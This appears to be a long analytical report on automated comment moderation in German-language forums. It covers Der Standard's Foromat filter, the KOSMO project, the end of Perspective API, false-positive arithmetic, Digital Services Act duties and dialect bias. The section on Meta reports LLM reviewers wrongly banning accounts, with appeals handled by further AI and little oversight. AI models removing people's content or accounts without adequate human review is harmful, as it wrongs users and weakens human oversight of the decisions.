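*Der Standard* told the regulator that its moderators deal with 40,000 to 50,000 posts a day and have to delete about 13,000 a week, or roughly 4%. The queue, at a quarter of all posts, would hold 70,000 to 87,500 a week. Even if every deleted post came from the queue, moderators would have approved more than four in five of the posts in it. This is consistent with a low threshold, which holds back many acceptable posts so that few bad ones are published.

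It is harder to tell how many bad posts Foromat releases. Moderators check a released post mainly when another user reports it, so the software gets far less feedback on its misses than on its false alarms. A forum with this design could also send its moderators a small random sample of released posts.

Foromat doesn't decide which posts to delete, and KommAustria found that moderators make all such decisions. The one exception is that, under the forum's terms, when a moderator deletes a post, the system automatically deletes the other posts in its thread so that they don't appear out of context. A polite reply to an insult can therefore disappear even though no person or classifier flagged it.

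The regulator nevertheless found that *Der Standard* had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, between February and June 2024. The newspaper told users only whether a post had been deleted for breaking the forum's terms or the law, and whether somebody had reported it. It didn't tell them in each case whether software had been involved, which rule they had broken or how they could challenge the decision. The newspaper argued that Foromat only sorts posts in advance, and that the volume made more detailed explanations impractical. In July 2024 it reported that it had changed its notices.

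Foromat still filters all posts, supported by manual checks, according to Der Standard's *DERSTANDARD Community* (2026), a brochure for advertisers. The Austrian regulatory agency RTR (2025) has approved €351,494 to replace or renew the newspaper's other moderation tools, which largely date from 2000. The newspaper wants to automate more of its workflows, involve users in moderation and run more forums with the same staff.

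The staff already depend heavily on the software. Kontrast's *Aus für Anonymität im Netz*, an undated interview, gives the newspaper's estimate of about 3,000 comments per moderator a day. At the 18 seconds per comment measured in the *Rheinische Post* pilot, a moderator would need 15 hours to read them all and just under four hours to read a quarter of them.

### Where people read everything

Community managers at the *Rheinische Post* checked every comment before publication. A classifier could have sorted their queue, but it could hardly have replaced them, since even GBERT trained on their own decisions often ranked acceptable comments as worse than blocked ones.

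*Reader Comment Analysis on Online News Platforms* (Risch, 2020) describes other newsrooms where moderators read only comments that users have reported, comments by new users, or discussions of controversial articles, unless they have time for more. A classifier is worth its cost there only if it finds more violations than these simple rules do in the same reading time.

Risch also summarises the rules of the news site *Zeit Online*. The first two forbid insults, discrimination and defamation. The others concern unsupported allegations, advertising, personal data, copyright, quotations and links. A comment with a toxicity score of zero can therefore still break the rules. Risch proposes a semi-automatic system in which a classifier distinguishes several kinds of toxic comment and moderators make the decisions.

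Public broadcasters put much of their effort into good comments. In Deutschlandradio's *Dialog gestalten* (2026), an online editor describes moderators who thank users for valuable contributions, ask them questions and put them in touch with one another. They also correct false claims, delete hateful comments and warn troublemakers. The broadcaster opened a new TikTok channel in January 2026, but its moderation resources stayed the same. Software that finds engaging comments could save moderators time, and a wrong suggestion would do little harm because they could ignore it.

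*HALLO LIEBE*, a white paper from Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, provides some support for this approach. Researchers tested styles of moderation with four television newsrooms, including the talk show *Hart aber fair* and the news programme *ZDFheute*. They surveyed 4,380 users and analysed nearly 16,000 comments. The Landesanstalt now advises moderators to respond more to good comments, because responding to bad ones draws attention to them. However, the white paper's findings come from the survey, so they show what users reported rather than how their comments changed.

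Stricter filtering alone seems to do little for the quality of a discussion. *Deliberative Kommentarqualität auf Social Media*, a study of 4,062 social media comments, found that a stricter setting of an AI word filter had no measurable effect on quality, while topics and platforms could make a difference. The filter may still have caught abuse, but removing insults doesn't add arguments to a discussion.

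### What moderators wanted from KOSMO

KOSMO was an attempt to build a moderation tool around the three labels of GermEval 2021, a competition its researchers helped organise as part of the project. It ran from 2020 to 2023 with federal funding. Its partners were Liquid Democracy (a non-profit that makes software for citizen participation), Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and a participation institute. The final report is Liquid Democracy's *KI-gestützte kollektiv-soziale Moderation von Online-Diskursen (KOSMO)* (2023).

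The software's dashboard marks uncivil, high-quality and fact-claiming comments and shows whether the classifier or a user flagged each one. Moderators can sort and filter the comments, and open one in its thread. They can then hide it, highlight it or reply to it. A highlighted comment gets a colour and a symbol, and a moderator's reply appears directly below the comment it answers. Moderators responsible for several discussions can see how many flagged comments are waiting in each.

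In the opening workshops, all the organisations consulted welcomed fair and transparent AI support, provided that the software fitted into their existing work, put the comments in order and suggested what to do. They explicitly did not want it to make moderation decisions itself. Because these organisations were partners of the project, their general approval is less informative than their refusal to hand over decisions.

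In October 2021, twelve people from public administration and public broadcasting, all of whom had moderated online discussions, tried the dashboard and then gave interviews. Most found it clear and intuitive, and all considered transparency decisive. They wanted explanations to help them justify individual decisions, work faster, keep control of the software, and answer the users concerned and the wider community.

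The researchers showed twelve moderators two designs. Those with little or average knowledge of AI, who mainly handled comments, preferred a version that highlights the words behind a flag. Those with more expertise and wider duties also wanted to give feedback that would improve the classifier. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence of what moderators prefer. The tested version detected only incivility, so the test gives no evidence on whether flags for engaging or fact-claiming comments help.

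In a second study, crowd workers with different levels of education labelled much of the final training data, so that the classifier would reflect the views of potential participants and not only the judgements of professionals or graduates.

The third test was meant to show whether KOSMO works in a real discussion. The team negotiated with the Berlin district of Pankow for a trial in spring 2023, but it fell through, mainly because of legal concerns about using the AI in real participation procedures. Possible users were also tied to other platforms and short of staff. Liquid Democracy lists reduced moderation effort among the project's achievements, but this claim is unsupported because, as it concedes in the same report, it can't say without this trial whether KOSMO makes moderation more efficient or discussions better.

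### When should a moderator step in?

The five experts consulted by Vecchi and colleagues hardly agreed on which comments needed a moderator, so a dashboard that sorts comments by that need may not match every moderator's priorities. The experts also differed on what the job was for. One mostly wanted to keep discussions on topic, while others put more weight on broadening them or on policing.

Constructiveness influenced the experts' decisions most. Crowd workers reacted more to misinformation, disrespect and inappropriate language. But in the best statistical model of the experts' decisions, the qualities of the comments explained only 13% of the variation, while differences between the experts explained 30%.

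The researchers had used models trained on earlier moderation to choose the comments. The models' predictions were almost unrelated to the experts' decisions, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.08. In one comment, a user sarcastically apologises for not meeting somebody's standards. The model classified it as not needing a moderator, but 75% of the annotators thought it did.

Separate flags for each reason a comment might need attention are more useful than a single score for "needs moderation", because a moderator who cares about keeping to the topic can filter for off-topic comments, and one who wants to answer readers can look for questions. The categories that *Der Standard*'s moderators chose for their daily work follow the same idea. According to Schabus and colleagues, the moderators also wanted to find the point at which a whole discussion turns negative, which can't be identified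 from a single comment.

### Popular is not the same as good

A forum needs examples of good comments to promote them automatically. Risch trained models on upvotes and replies to find the most engaging comments, so that readers wouldn't have to scroll through thousands. This older sense of "engaging" depends on readers' reactions.

The main advantage of votes is that they are free. The *Der Standard* dataset alone contains about 4.9 million, while GermEval 2021 has only a few thousand labelled comments. Users also keep voting on comments about new topics, which should help a classifier keep up with those topics.

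A model trained to predict replies could learn to promote provocations, because people also respond to comments that annoy them. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter. It also cites a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to produce larger and deeper reply trees.

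Upvotes are less exposed to this problem, but early comments collect more of them because more people see those comments. Readers may also vote for opinions they share. *Der Standard* asks users whether a post is "well worth reading", which is a better question than whether they like it, but users can still vote for posts because they like them. The forum's rules forbid flooding it with votes.

The objection rules out ranking by replies alone. Votes are still useful for choosing among comments that a classifier has found engaging and not toxic. A person should make the final choice, as moderators at *Der Standard* do when they pin comments. They told Kontrast that they pin a range of good arguments and avoid posts that stir people up, because the pinned comments set an example.

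Early classifiers were already good enough to suggest posts to editors. In the experiments of Schabus and colleagues, the best classifier for personal stories found 81% of them, and 62% of its suggestions were right. For inappropriate posts, the same method found 58%, but only 13% of its flags were right. An editor can quickly skip the roughly four in ten story suggestions that are wrong, but 13% precision is far too low for deleting posts automatically.

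### The end of Perspective API

Forums that don't train their own classifier can use an external service. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which has scored comments for toxicity free of charge since 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. It covers 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing the service because AI has evolved, demand for a separate tool has fallen and the company is turning to new challenges. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

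Hartmann and colleagues examined 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Without Perspective, researchers lose a common measure and will be unable to repeat or check earlier measurements. To reduce this loss, the team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Publishers also lose a service that was fast, free and easy to connect to a comment section.

It also had serious faults. It ignored everything after the first 501 characters, while a post on *Der Standard* can have up to 1,000 including the headline. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that it rated German as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Jigsaw also retrained the model without offering a version that stayed the same. When other researchers rescored a well-known English test set, the number of texts rated toxic had fallen by 49%. Retraining could therefore have suddenly shrunk the queue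 of a forum with a fixed threshold, even if its users' behaviour hadn't changed.

The scores were also easy to misread, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 was accurate for that collection, so that the odds of toxicity were 0.7 to 0.3. In a forum where only 4% of comments are toxic, the odds become

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.04 ÷ 0.96) = 0.097

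which is a probability of about 9%. Such a score would be a reason to look at the comment but not to remove it.

None of the obvious replacements satisfies Hartmann and colleagues. Detoxify is free and open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data, covers only seven languages and tends to treat any swearing as toxic. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but it has 13 fixed categories and the company can change its model, so users would be as dependent as before. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take the definition of forbidden content from a prompt. The researchers worry that everybody will write a different prompt and nobody will keep track of the versions.

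That last objection matters less for a forum, because a newspaper doesn't need its scores to be comparable with everyone else's. Its classifier has to apply the newspaper's own rules, so an open model with a prompt based on those rules is a promising choice, provided the forum records every change to the prompt and tests it on German comments. KOSMO's classifiers are open source and made for German, but Liquid Democracy found no business model that would cover the cost of labelling new data and developing the classifiers further.

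A forum that switches from Perspective to another system can't simply keep its old threshold, because 0.7 on one system may correspond to 0.4 on another. While Perspective is still running, the forum can score a few thousand recent comments with both systems and find the new threshold that sends about the same number to its moderators. The moderators should read the comments on which the two systems disagree before the switch.

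## How many acceptable comments are flagged or removed?

The best toxic run of 2021 found 55% of the toxic comments in the GermEval test set and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. About 70% of its flags were right, but then 37% of the comments in that test set were toxic. Suppose a forum uses the same classifier on 10,000 comments, of which only 5% are toxic. That is slightly more than the share of posts that *Der Standard*'s moderators delete. The forum has 500 toxic comments and 9,500 others:

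toxic comments caught = 0.5486 × 500 = 274

other comments flagged = 0.1397 × 9,500 = 1,327

share of flags that are right = 274 ÷ (274 + 1,327) = 17%

The classifier is as good as before, but five out of six of its flags are now wrong because acceptable comments outnumber toxic ones 19 to 1.

If moderators read every flagged comment, they spend time on 1,327 acceptable ones, and some users' comments are delayed. The list is still useful, because 274 of its 1,601 comments are toxic, compared with about 80 in a random selection of the same size. If the software deletes every flagged comment, it removes one in seven acceptable comments. A user who posts ten acceptable comments would then have a 78% chance of losing at least one if the mistakes were random. They probably aren't, because people tend to repeat the same wording, so some users would lose many comments and others none.

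### How the result moves

A flag multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by recall ÷ false-positive rate, which for this classifier is about 3.9. At a toxic share of 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3.9:19. The table repeats the calculation for other forums with 10,000 comments:

| Toxic share | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 1,383 | 4% |
| 5% | 274 | 1,327 | 17% |
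| 10% | 549 | 1,258 | 30% |
| 20% | 1,097 | 1,118 | 50% |
| 37% | 2,030 | 880 | 70% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes between the first three rows. What changes is the number of toxic comments there are to find.

Two other runs from 2021 can stand in for a higher and a lower threshold, although they come from different systems. At a toxic share of 5%, they would do this:

| Run | Caught (of 500) | Wrongly flagged (of 9,500) | Flags that are right |
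|---|---|---|---|
| FH-SWF SG (cautious) | 217 | 800 | 21% |
| FHAC, best run | 274 | 1,327 | 17% |
| FHAC, second-best run | 393 | 3,215 | 11% |

The cautious run flags a quarter as many acceptable comments as the least cautious one, but nearly four in five of its flags are wrong. For nine in ten flags to be right at a recall of 55%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 30 of the 9,500 acceptable comments, or 0.3%. The 2021 winner's rate was more than forty times as high. A forum could get closer to 0.3% by setting a very high threshold, but it would then catch far fewer toxic comments.

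The 14% may be an overestimate for a calm forum, because the acceptable comments in the test set came from heated political threads and were probably harder to tell from toxic ones.

On the other hand, 17% may be too low, since at least 28% of GermEval's toxic comments from 2020 were labelled toxic only for sarcasm or writing in capitals. If the same share applies to the 274 comments caught, a forum that allows both would count at least 77 of them as acceptable too.

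### Higher scores for the same text in German

Perspective API, the Google service that closes at the end of December, had a problem particular to German. For *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored three collections of texts with it:

| Texts | Number | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets from 11 European countries, 2018 to 2021 | 2.7 million | 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 0.023 elsewhere |
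| Tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, November 2020 to June 2021 | 1.2 million German, 1.5 million Italian | 0.132 German, 0.026 Italian |
| Summaries of random Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English | 12,279 pages | higher in German |

To test whether German speakers were ruder about vaccines than Italians, the researchers machine-translated the tweets into English and scored them again. The median score of the German tweets fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

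The German scores were also oddly distributed. In other languages the scores were spread smoothly, so any one score was rare. In German, a few scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of the total. Umlauts weren't the cause, because German tweets without them showed the same pattern and Swedish tweets, which also use ä and ö, didn't. The researchers also trained two simple classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of these scores, but neither did better than guessing. The cause remains unknown because only Google could inspect the model.

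Nogara and colleagues took 10,000 of the German vaccine tweets and compared how many a platform would remove based on their German and English scores if it removed everything above a threshold. Across many thresholds, the German scores led to a median increase in removals of 430% for tweets and 410% for users, whose score was the average of their tweets. The paper describes this as four times more, but an increase of 430% means more than five times as many. At 0.7, the threshold that Perspective's documentation recommended, the platform would remove about ten times as many tweets with the German scores as with the English ones.

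Machine translation may soften a text by missing a German swear word or replacing it with a milder one, in which case the English score is too low rather than the German one too high. The researchers offer three answers to this objection. First, scores hardly changed when they translated Italian tweets into English, so translation into English doesn't always soften a text. But the software may still handle German slang worse than Italian slang. The second answer is stronger. They translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, so both versions were machine-translated, and report similar results, though they don't give the figures. Third, they point to Wikipedia, where no translation was involved and hardly anybody swears.

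Together these answers make it very likely that the bias was real. Its size is less certain, because some softening may have added to the gap. One of the paper's supporting results is also weaker than it looks. Nogara and colleagues report that the gap between the two scores was largest for tweets with high German scores (a correlation of 0.9). But most English scores were close to zero, so the gap nearly equalled the German score and a high correlation was almost inevitable.

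The experiment shows that one threshold can't suit both languages, but not how many of the extra removals would have been mistakes, because nobody labelled these tweets by hand. A platform that chose 0.7 after testing on English comments would have treated German users far more harshly. A purely German forum could have compensated with a higher threshold, but its moderators still couldn't have ranked comments that had the same score. The experiment covered no other toxicity model, so a forum that replaces Perspective with another multilingual service would do well to repeat the translation test on a few hundred of its own comments.

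### What the law requires

How many acceptable comments platforms remove, rather than just flag, depends partly on what the law requires. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required social networks to delete obviously illegal content within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million, according to Leuzinger. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year about unlawful content also had to publish a report every six months, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The act didn't apply to newspaper comment sections.

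Critics of Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) feared over-moderation, the hiding or removal of comments that break neither the law nor the forum's rules. A network risked a fine for leaving an illegal post up but not for deleting a lawful one. Their reasoning fits the formula for thresholds, since making a miss more expensive than a wrong removal lowers the best threshold for removing a comment.

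The Digital Services Act has since taken the German act's place. It still requires platforms to deal with illegal content once somebody reports it, but sets no 24-hour deadline, and it adds duties towards the person whose comment disappears:

- The platform has to give reasons, including the rule or law in question and whether software was involved.
- It has to offer a free appeal, and may not leave the decision on that appeal to software alone.
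- A user who loses the appeal can turn to a certified body for out-of-court settlement, although its decisions don't bind the platform.
- The platform has to publish indicators of how often its automated tools are wrong, and the largest platforms have to break these down by language.

Small companies are exempt from most of this. For the others, a wrong removal now has a price too, if only in paperwork.

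### Why an error rate can mislead

The reported error rates don't measure how many acceptable comments a platform removes, because it usually learns of a wrong removal only when somebody complains. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, 200 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 200 users appeal, as do 20 users whose comments did break the rules, and the platform restores 25 comments. It can then correctly report that it reversed 2.5% of its removals, or 50% of the removals that users challenged, although the true error rate is 20%.

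The same caution applies to figures from out-of-court settlement. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes from across the EU between October 2025 and September 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned about three quarters of the platforms' decisions. The number of wrongly removed posts can't be calculated from these figures, because the centre couldn't review the content in every case, people are more likely to start a dispute they expect to win, and some disputes concern posts that a platform refused to remove. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the centre found more than 1,700 decisions wrong, some for removing too much and some for removing too little.

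The three quarters do show that the platforms' own checks leave many mistakes uncorrected. In *User-Rights-Co-CEO über KI-Moderation in sozialen Medien* (2026), Niklas Eder of User Rights, a German settlement body, says that decisions are sometimes quite clearly wrong. User Rights sees only contested cases, so his impression is no better a measure of the error rate than the centre's figures.

### Lawful comments among the deleted ones

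For The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), legal experts examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were lawful. The lowest share in any of the three countries was 87.5%. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*, a Tech Policy Press article by the same writers, states that the sample covered 60 of the largest pages and channels. According to Leuzinger, media organisations and politicians run them.

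The think tank, which campaigns for free expression, suggests that fear of penalties may lead to excessive deletion. The figures are compatible with that, but they would look much the same without such fear. Most rude comments are lawful, and even among the extremist network's tweets in the 2026 defamation data, few met the legal standard. A page that followed its rules and deleted only insults, spam and off-topic remarks could therefore easily reach 99% lawful deletions.

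It also matters who deleted the comments. The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* notes that platforms, pages or channels could have removed them. The Network Enforcement Act threatened the platforms with fines, so it explains little if a newspaper's social media team deleted comments from its own page. The better criticism in that summary is that only 25% of the pages and channels published specific moderation practices. On the rest, users couldn't know which extra rules applied, and outsiders can't judge whether a deletion followed any.

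The first reports under the German act point the other way. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* gives the share of reported content that each service removed or blocked in the first half of 2018:

| Service | Removed or blocked |
|---|---|
| Google (Google+) | 46% |
| YouTube | 27% |
| Facebook | 21% |
| Twitter | 10% |

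The platforms didn't delete everything that was reported, and none had paid a fine by then. But a removal rate of 21% could still be too high if only one report in ten was justified, or too low if half were. Facebook's figure is also based on only 1,704 reports, of which 362 led to action. That is so few for a network of its size that most complaints must have gone through other channels.

Settling the dispute would require judging a random sample of removed comments against both the law and the rules under which they were removed. Neither the think tank's percentages nor the platforms' reports are based on such a review, so they don't measure over-moderation in Germany, though it is plausible.

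### Meta's automated reviewers

In 2026 complaints shifted from the law to automation, especially at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the company's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users who appealed often had to deal with more AI. Letting software alone decide such appeals by EU users would break the Digital Services Act.

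The best-documented cases come from the autumn. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, traces them to court filings, Meta's own statements and the outlets that first reported them:

- On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action, as the broadcaster MS NOW reported. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone first blamed unusually high activity. A day later he said that security systems had detected a tool built on the AI model Claude reading profiles and posts.
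- The campaign of Brazil's president Lula accused Meta before the electoral court of restricting his posts. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* found internal messages in which staff acknowledged that his accounts had faced more restrictions than his opponent's. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors.
- A US Senate candidate in Florida also ran into restrictions, which Meta again put down to errors in its systems.

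These cases are serious, but they provide little evidence about toxicity classifiers. According to Stone's second explanation, the No Kings suspension was unrelated to what the coalition wrote. Suspending an account is also different from removing a comment, and much harsher.

In defence of its reviewing as a whole, Meta told the *Financial Times* that its large language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. By June the models had replaced people for about half of all review requests, and Meta was aiming for at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight.

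The claim may well be true, since LLMs have improved a lot and human reviewers make many mistakes too. But 13% fewer errors is a modest gain. If people get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong, and they would be back to about 100 mistakes if they handled 15% more cases. The figure also doesn't separate wrong removals from missed violations, or German comments from English ones. A model could make fewer errors overall and still remove more acceptable German comments than a German-speaking reviewer would.

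*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes organisations and individuals in Germany who lost their Meta accounts without a clear explanation. Many of the accounts were queer or progressive, and critics accuse Meta of censorship. Individual cases can't show whether classifiers treat some groups worse than others.

Meta has since averted an EU fine by agreeing that within four months it will simplify the reporting of illegal content and improve the ways to contest a deletion, according to Chris (2026) in *Meta muss das Melden rechtswidriger Inhalte vereinfachen*. The netzpolitik.org reporter Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that wrongful account suspensions remain unsolved. Easier reporting may even increase the number of posts that the same software has to check.

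### The cost of leaving comments up

A forum could avoid wrong removals by removing nothing, but toxic comments would then stay visible to readers and to the people they attack. In the forum with 10,000 comments, the best run of 2021 misses 226 of the 500 toxic ones, and the cautious run misses 283.

Abuse seems to drive some commenters away. According to Nogara and colleagues, Smirnov and others studied 57 million comments from six language editions of Wikipedia, including the German one, and found that toxic comments could substantially reduce what volunteer editors contribute. Nogara and colleagues list this study among those that the bias in Perspective might affect, so the German result needs some care. In Austria, 37% of people surveyed in 2025 had come across online hate in the previous three months, up from 31% in 2023, according to News.at's *Hass im Netz gestiegen* (2026). The posts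 most often targeted political or social views, followed by religion and ethnicity. These figures don't show how many people stopped commenting as a result. Such losses are hard to count because someone who never posts has no comment to restore or decision to appeal.

*New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* notes that the Network Enforcement Act's effect on free speech has received much attention, while its effect on hate speech has received surprisingly little, partly because of a lack of accessible data. The public seems less worried about removals than critics are. *Public attitudes on content moderation and freedom of expression*, from bidt, describes a survey report that found a preference for stronger moderation to protect users.

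Forums may also have good reasons for rules stricter than the law. The Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama reserves the right to delete claims that users keep posting after it has refuted them. In *Faire Moderation*, Wannenmacher (2026) gives the invented example of a user who says that a years-old photo shows yesterday's demonstration. The first time, the editors should reply and link to the original. If the same claim keeps coming back without new evidence, they may delete it, because answering every repetition takes time away from other research. An objection such as "your source covers a different period" is new and has to stay.

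A lawyer would call the tenth copy of the photo claim lawful, and a toxicity classifier would rightly give it a low score. Removing it would count as over-moderation in a study that looked only at the law, but not under Mimikama's published rules. Software that automatically deletes near-copies of a refuted claim might also delete one that adds a new source.

### Which removals do users find fair?

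Andrea Wiesner put this to 572 Austrian internet users aged 18 to 69, a representative sample. In Wiesner (2026), in *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, the comments to be moderated were all lawful, so the question was what a forum should do beyond its legal duties. Each participant rated randomly assigned scenarios that differed in four respects:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The comment | an insult or misinformation |
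| The moderator | a person or an AI |
| An explanation | given or not |
| The response | deletion, a warning label, a reminder of the rules, or counterspeech (a reply that contradicts the comment) |

This gives 32 combinations. Because readers were randomly assigned to them, differences in the ratings reflect the scenarios rather than the readers.

The participants generally favoured deleting insults, but for misinformation they preferred engaging with the writer, for example through counterspeech. They accepted decisions by people more readily than decisions by AI. Their political identity and attitude to censorship also affected the ratings, so the same deletion can seem fair to some forum users and unfair to others.

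The participants judged invented cases as bystanders, and someone whose comment has just been removed may feel differently. Wannenmacher adds that the experiment measured acceptance, not whether a reply corrects a false belief or a deletion stops it from spreading. He also objects that the people under attack are owed fairness, whether or not a deletion is popular.

Even so, the results suggest different uses for the two flags. Deleting insults after a moderator has confirmed the toxic flag is roughly what most participants would accept. A fact-claiming flag should lead to a reply if the claim turns out to be false, and rarely to a deletion. Wannenmacher proposes that when a comment contains both an insult and a serious question, the forum should remove the insult and address the question separately, which a classifier with one score per comment can't do.

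Moderators seem to make a similar distinction between clear and unclear cases. Wiesner, Schäfer and Lecheler found that moderators delete clear cases, sometimes automatically, and respond to comments in a "gray area" by talking to the users. The moderators would like better technology but don't trust it to judge comments that depend heavily on context.

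## Are the errors spread equally across dialects and groups?

A classifier that wrongly flags 14% of a forum's acceptable comments overall might flag 10% of those in standard German and 30% of those in dialect. Two studies of German dialect come close to measuring such a gap. The evidence is better for comments that name Muslims, refugees or other groups, although it comes from older models.

### What equal treatment would mean

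Suppose a forum receives 1,100 comments, a fifth of them in dialect:

| | Standard German | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable comments | 800 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Toxic comments | 80 | 20 |
| Missed | 36 (45%) | 5 (25%) |

The second row gives the false-positive rate for each group. The last row gives the false-negative rate, the share of comments that deserve a flag but don't get one (1 minus recall). Errors are unequal if either rate differs between groups whose comments equally deserve a flag. Equalised odds, the measure behind the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights report *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), requires both rates to be the same for every group.

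In the invented forum, both kinds of error are spread unequally, but in opposite directions. The classifier is three times as likely to flag an acceptable comment if it is written in dialect. It also catches more of the abuse in dialect, so the targets of that abuse are better protected. A classifier that simply flags one group's comments more readily will always produce this pattern.

A classifier that satisfies equalised odds will still flag one group more often if that group writes more toxic comments. Its flags can also be less reliable for one group than another, because precision depends on how common toxic comments are. If the error rates are the same for a group that rarely writes toxic comments and one that often does, a flag is much more likely to be wrong for the first group.

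The answer also depends on whether "group" means the people who write the comments or the people mentioned in them. A classifier that wrongly flags comments containing the word "Muslim" might flag every comment in which a Catholic uses the word to defend a mosque, but none from a Muslim user who writes about football.

### Four ways to get there

The tokenizer can put dialect at a disadvantage before the text reaches the network, by cutting spellings such as "gwusst" (for "gewusst", known) into fragments. The network can still learn what the fragments mean together, but only if they appear together often enough in the training data.

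Errors are often spread unequally across dialects, because most German-language training data don't focus on Austrian German. *AustroTox* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) lists the public German datasets on offensive language and names only two earlier ones that do, both from *Der Standard*. The others may contain few Viennese insults for a model to learn from, and even fewer examples of friendly Viennese swearing.

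Annotators can also introduce the error. An annotator from Hamburg may mistake a gruff Bavarian remark for an insult or miss a real one. If that error gets into the gold labels, a classifier that repeats it is marked correct, so the usual benchmark can't reveal the problem.

Topic bias can also make errors unequal across groups, because it can lead a classifier to treat the word "refugee" as a sign of abuse.

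### Swearing in Austrian German

AustroTox contains 4,562 comments from *Der Standard*'s forum, posted in one week of November 2021 under 532 articles and discussions. Pachinger and colleagues scored 123,108 posts with Perspective API to get a mix of comments that existing software would and wouldn't rate as toxic. They took all 873 posts that scored above 0.9 and drew the rest at random from four lower score ranges, in roughly equal numbers.

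Students of data science and linguistics labelled the comments as part of their courses. Most were Austrian and aged 19 to 26, and each labelled 200 to 300 comments. They saw the article's title, decided whether the comment was offensive, and marked any vulgar words and the target of any offence. Annotators who found "too much dialect" in the comments could switch to an English task. This probably improved the labels, since those who stayed were more likely to understand the comments.

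Alpha for offensive against not offensive was 0.49, even after the researchers had corrected 390 comments with implausible markings. Most comments had five votes, which the researchers combined as follows:

| Votes for "offensive" | Result |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 5 of 5 | offensive |
| 2 of 5 | discarded |
| 0 or 1 of 5 | not offensive |

This rule discards comments that most annotators accepted but two found offensive, which are the kind a classifier is likely to flag. A false-positive rate measured on the remaining comments would therefore probably be too low. The sampling has the opposite effect, because harmless comments that Perspective rated as toxic are far more common in the dataset than in the forum.

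The annotators' markings show how loosely swearing and offence are connected:

| | Offensive | Not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulgar** | 1,106 | 437 |
| **Not vulgar** | 712 | 2,307 |

One of the 437 vulgar but inoffensive comments reads "Oh, oh, warum samma scheiße?" (Oh, oh, why are we shit?), where "samma" is a dialect form of "sind wir". The writer insults only a group they belong to. In another comment, the writer uses an obscenity to admire an interception in American football.

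A filter that flags every comment containing a word the annotators marked as vulgar would catch 61% of the offensive comments and wrongly flag 16% of the others, for a macro-F1 of 0.73. The best of the fine-tuned transformers that Pachinger and colleagues tested reached 0.76. The filter has an unfair advantage, since no software has the annotators' markings to work from. Still, a classifier could get most of the way to 0.76 by recognising swear words, and it would then treat people who swear amiably as badly as those who swear at somebody.

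The researchers compared five fine-tuned German models with four prompted LLMs. The table gives the best result of each kind:

| | Fine-tuned German models | Prompted GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the vulgar words (F1) | 0.71 | 0.43 (GPT-3.5), 0.41 (GPT-4) |
| Judging offensiveness (macro-F1) | 0.76 | 0.72 (GPT-3.5), 0.81 (GPT-4) |

These models date from 2023, and today's LLMs would probably do better on both tasks. Pachinger and colleagues explain the first row by noting that finding vulgar words is largely a matter of vocabulary and that the comments contain Austrian swear words rarely found elsewhere. That is plausible, but fine-tuning also teaches a model which words these annotators considered vulgar and where they began and ended each marking. GPT-4 had only a short instruction and at most five examples, so it could have lost points for marking "crazy" differently from the annotators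 even if it knew every Austrian swear word.

AustroTox shows that models can learn to recognise Austrian vulgarity from a few thousand comments, and that a model can be good at judging whether a comment is offensive without being good at marking swear words. It doesn't show whether any of the models is biased against dialect, because the comments aren't labelled for dialect and so the false-positive rates for dialect and standard German can't be compared. Adding those labels would take fairly little work, since the comments and individual votes are public and a few Austrians could sort the 2,744 inoffensive comments into dialect, standard German and mixtures of the two.

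### What LLMs assume about dialect speakers

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, according to a survey cited in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025). In that paper, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues tested whether LLMs reproduce the stereotypes that linguists have found in humans: that dialect speakers are uneducated, careless, closed-minded, rural and temperamental, but also friendly.

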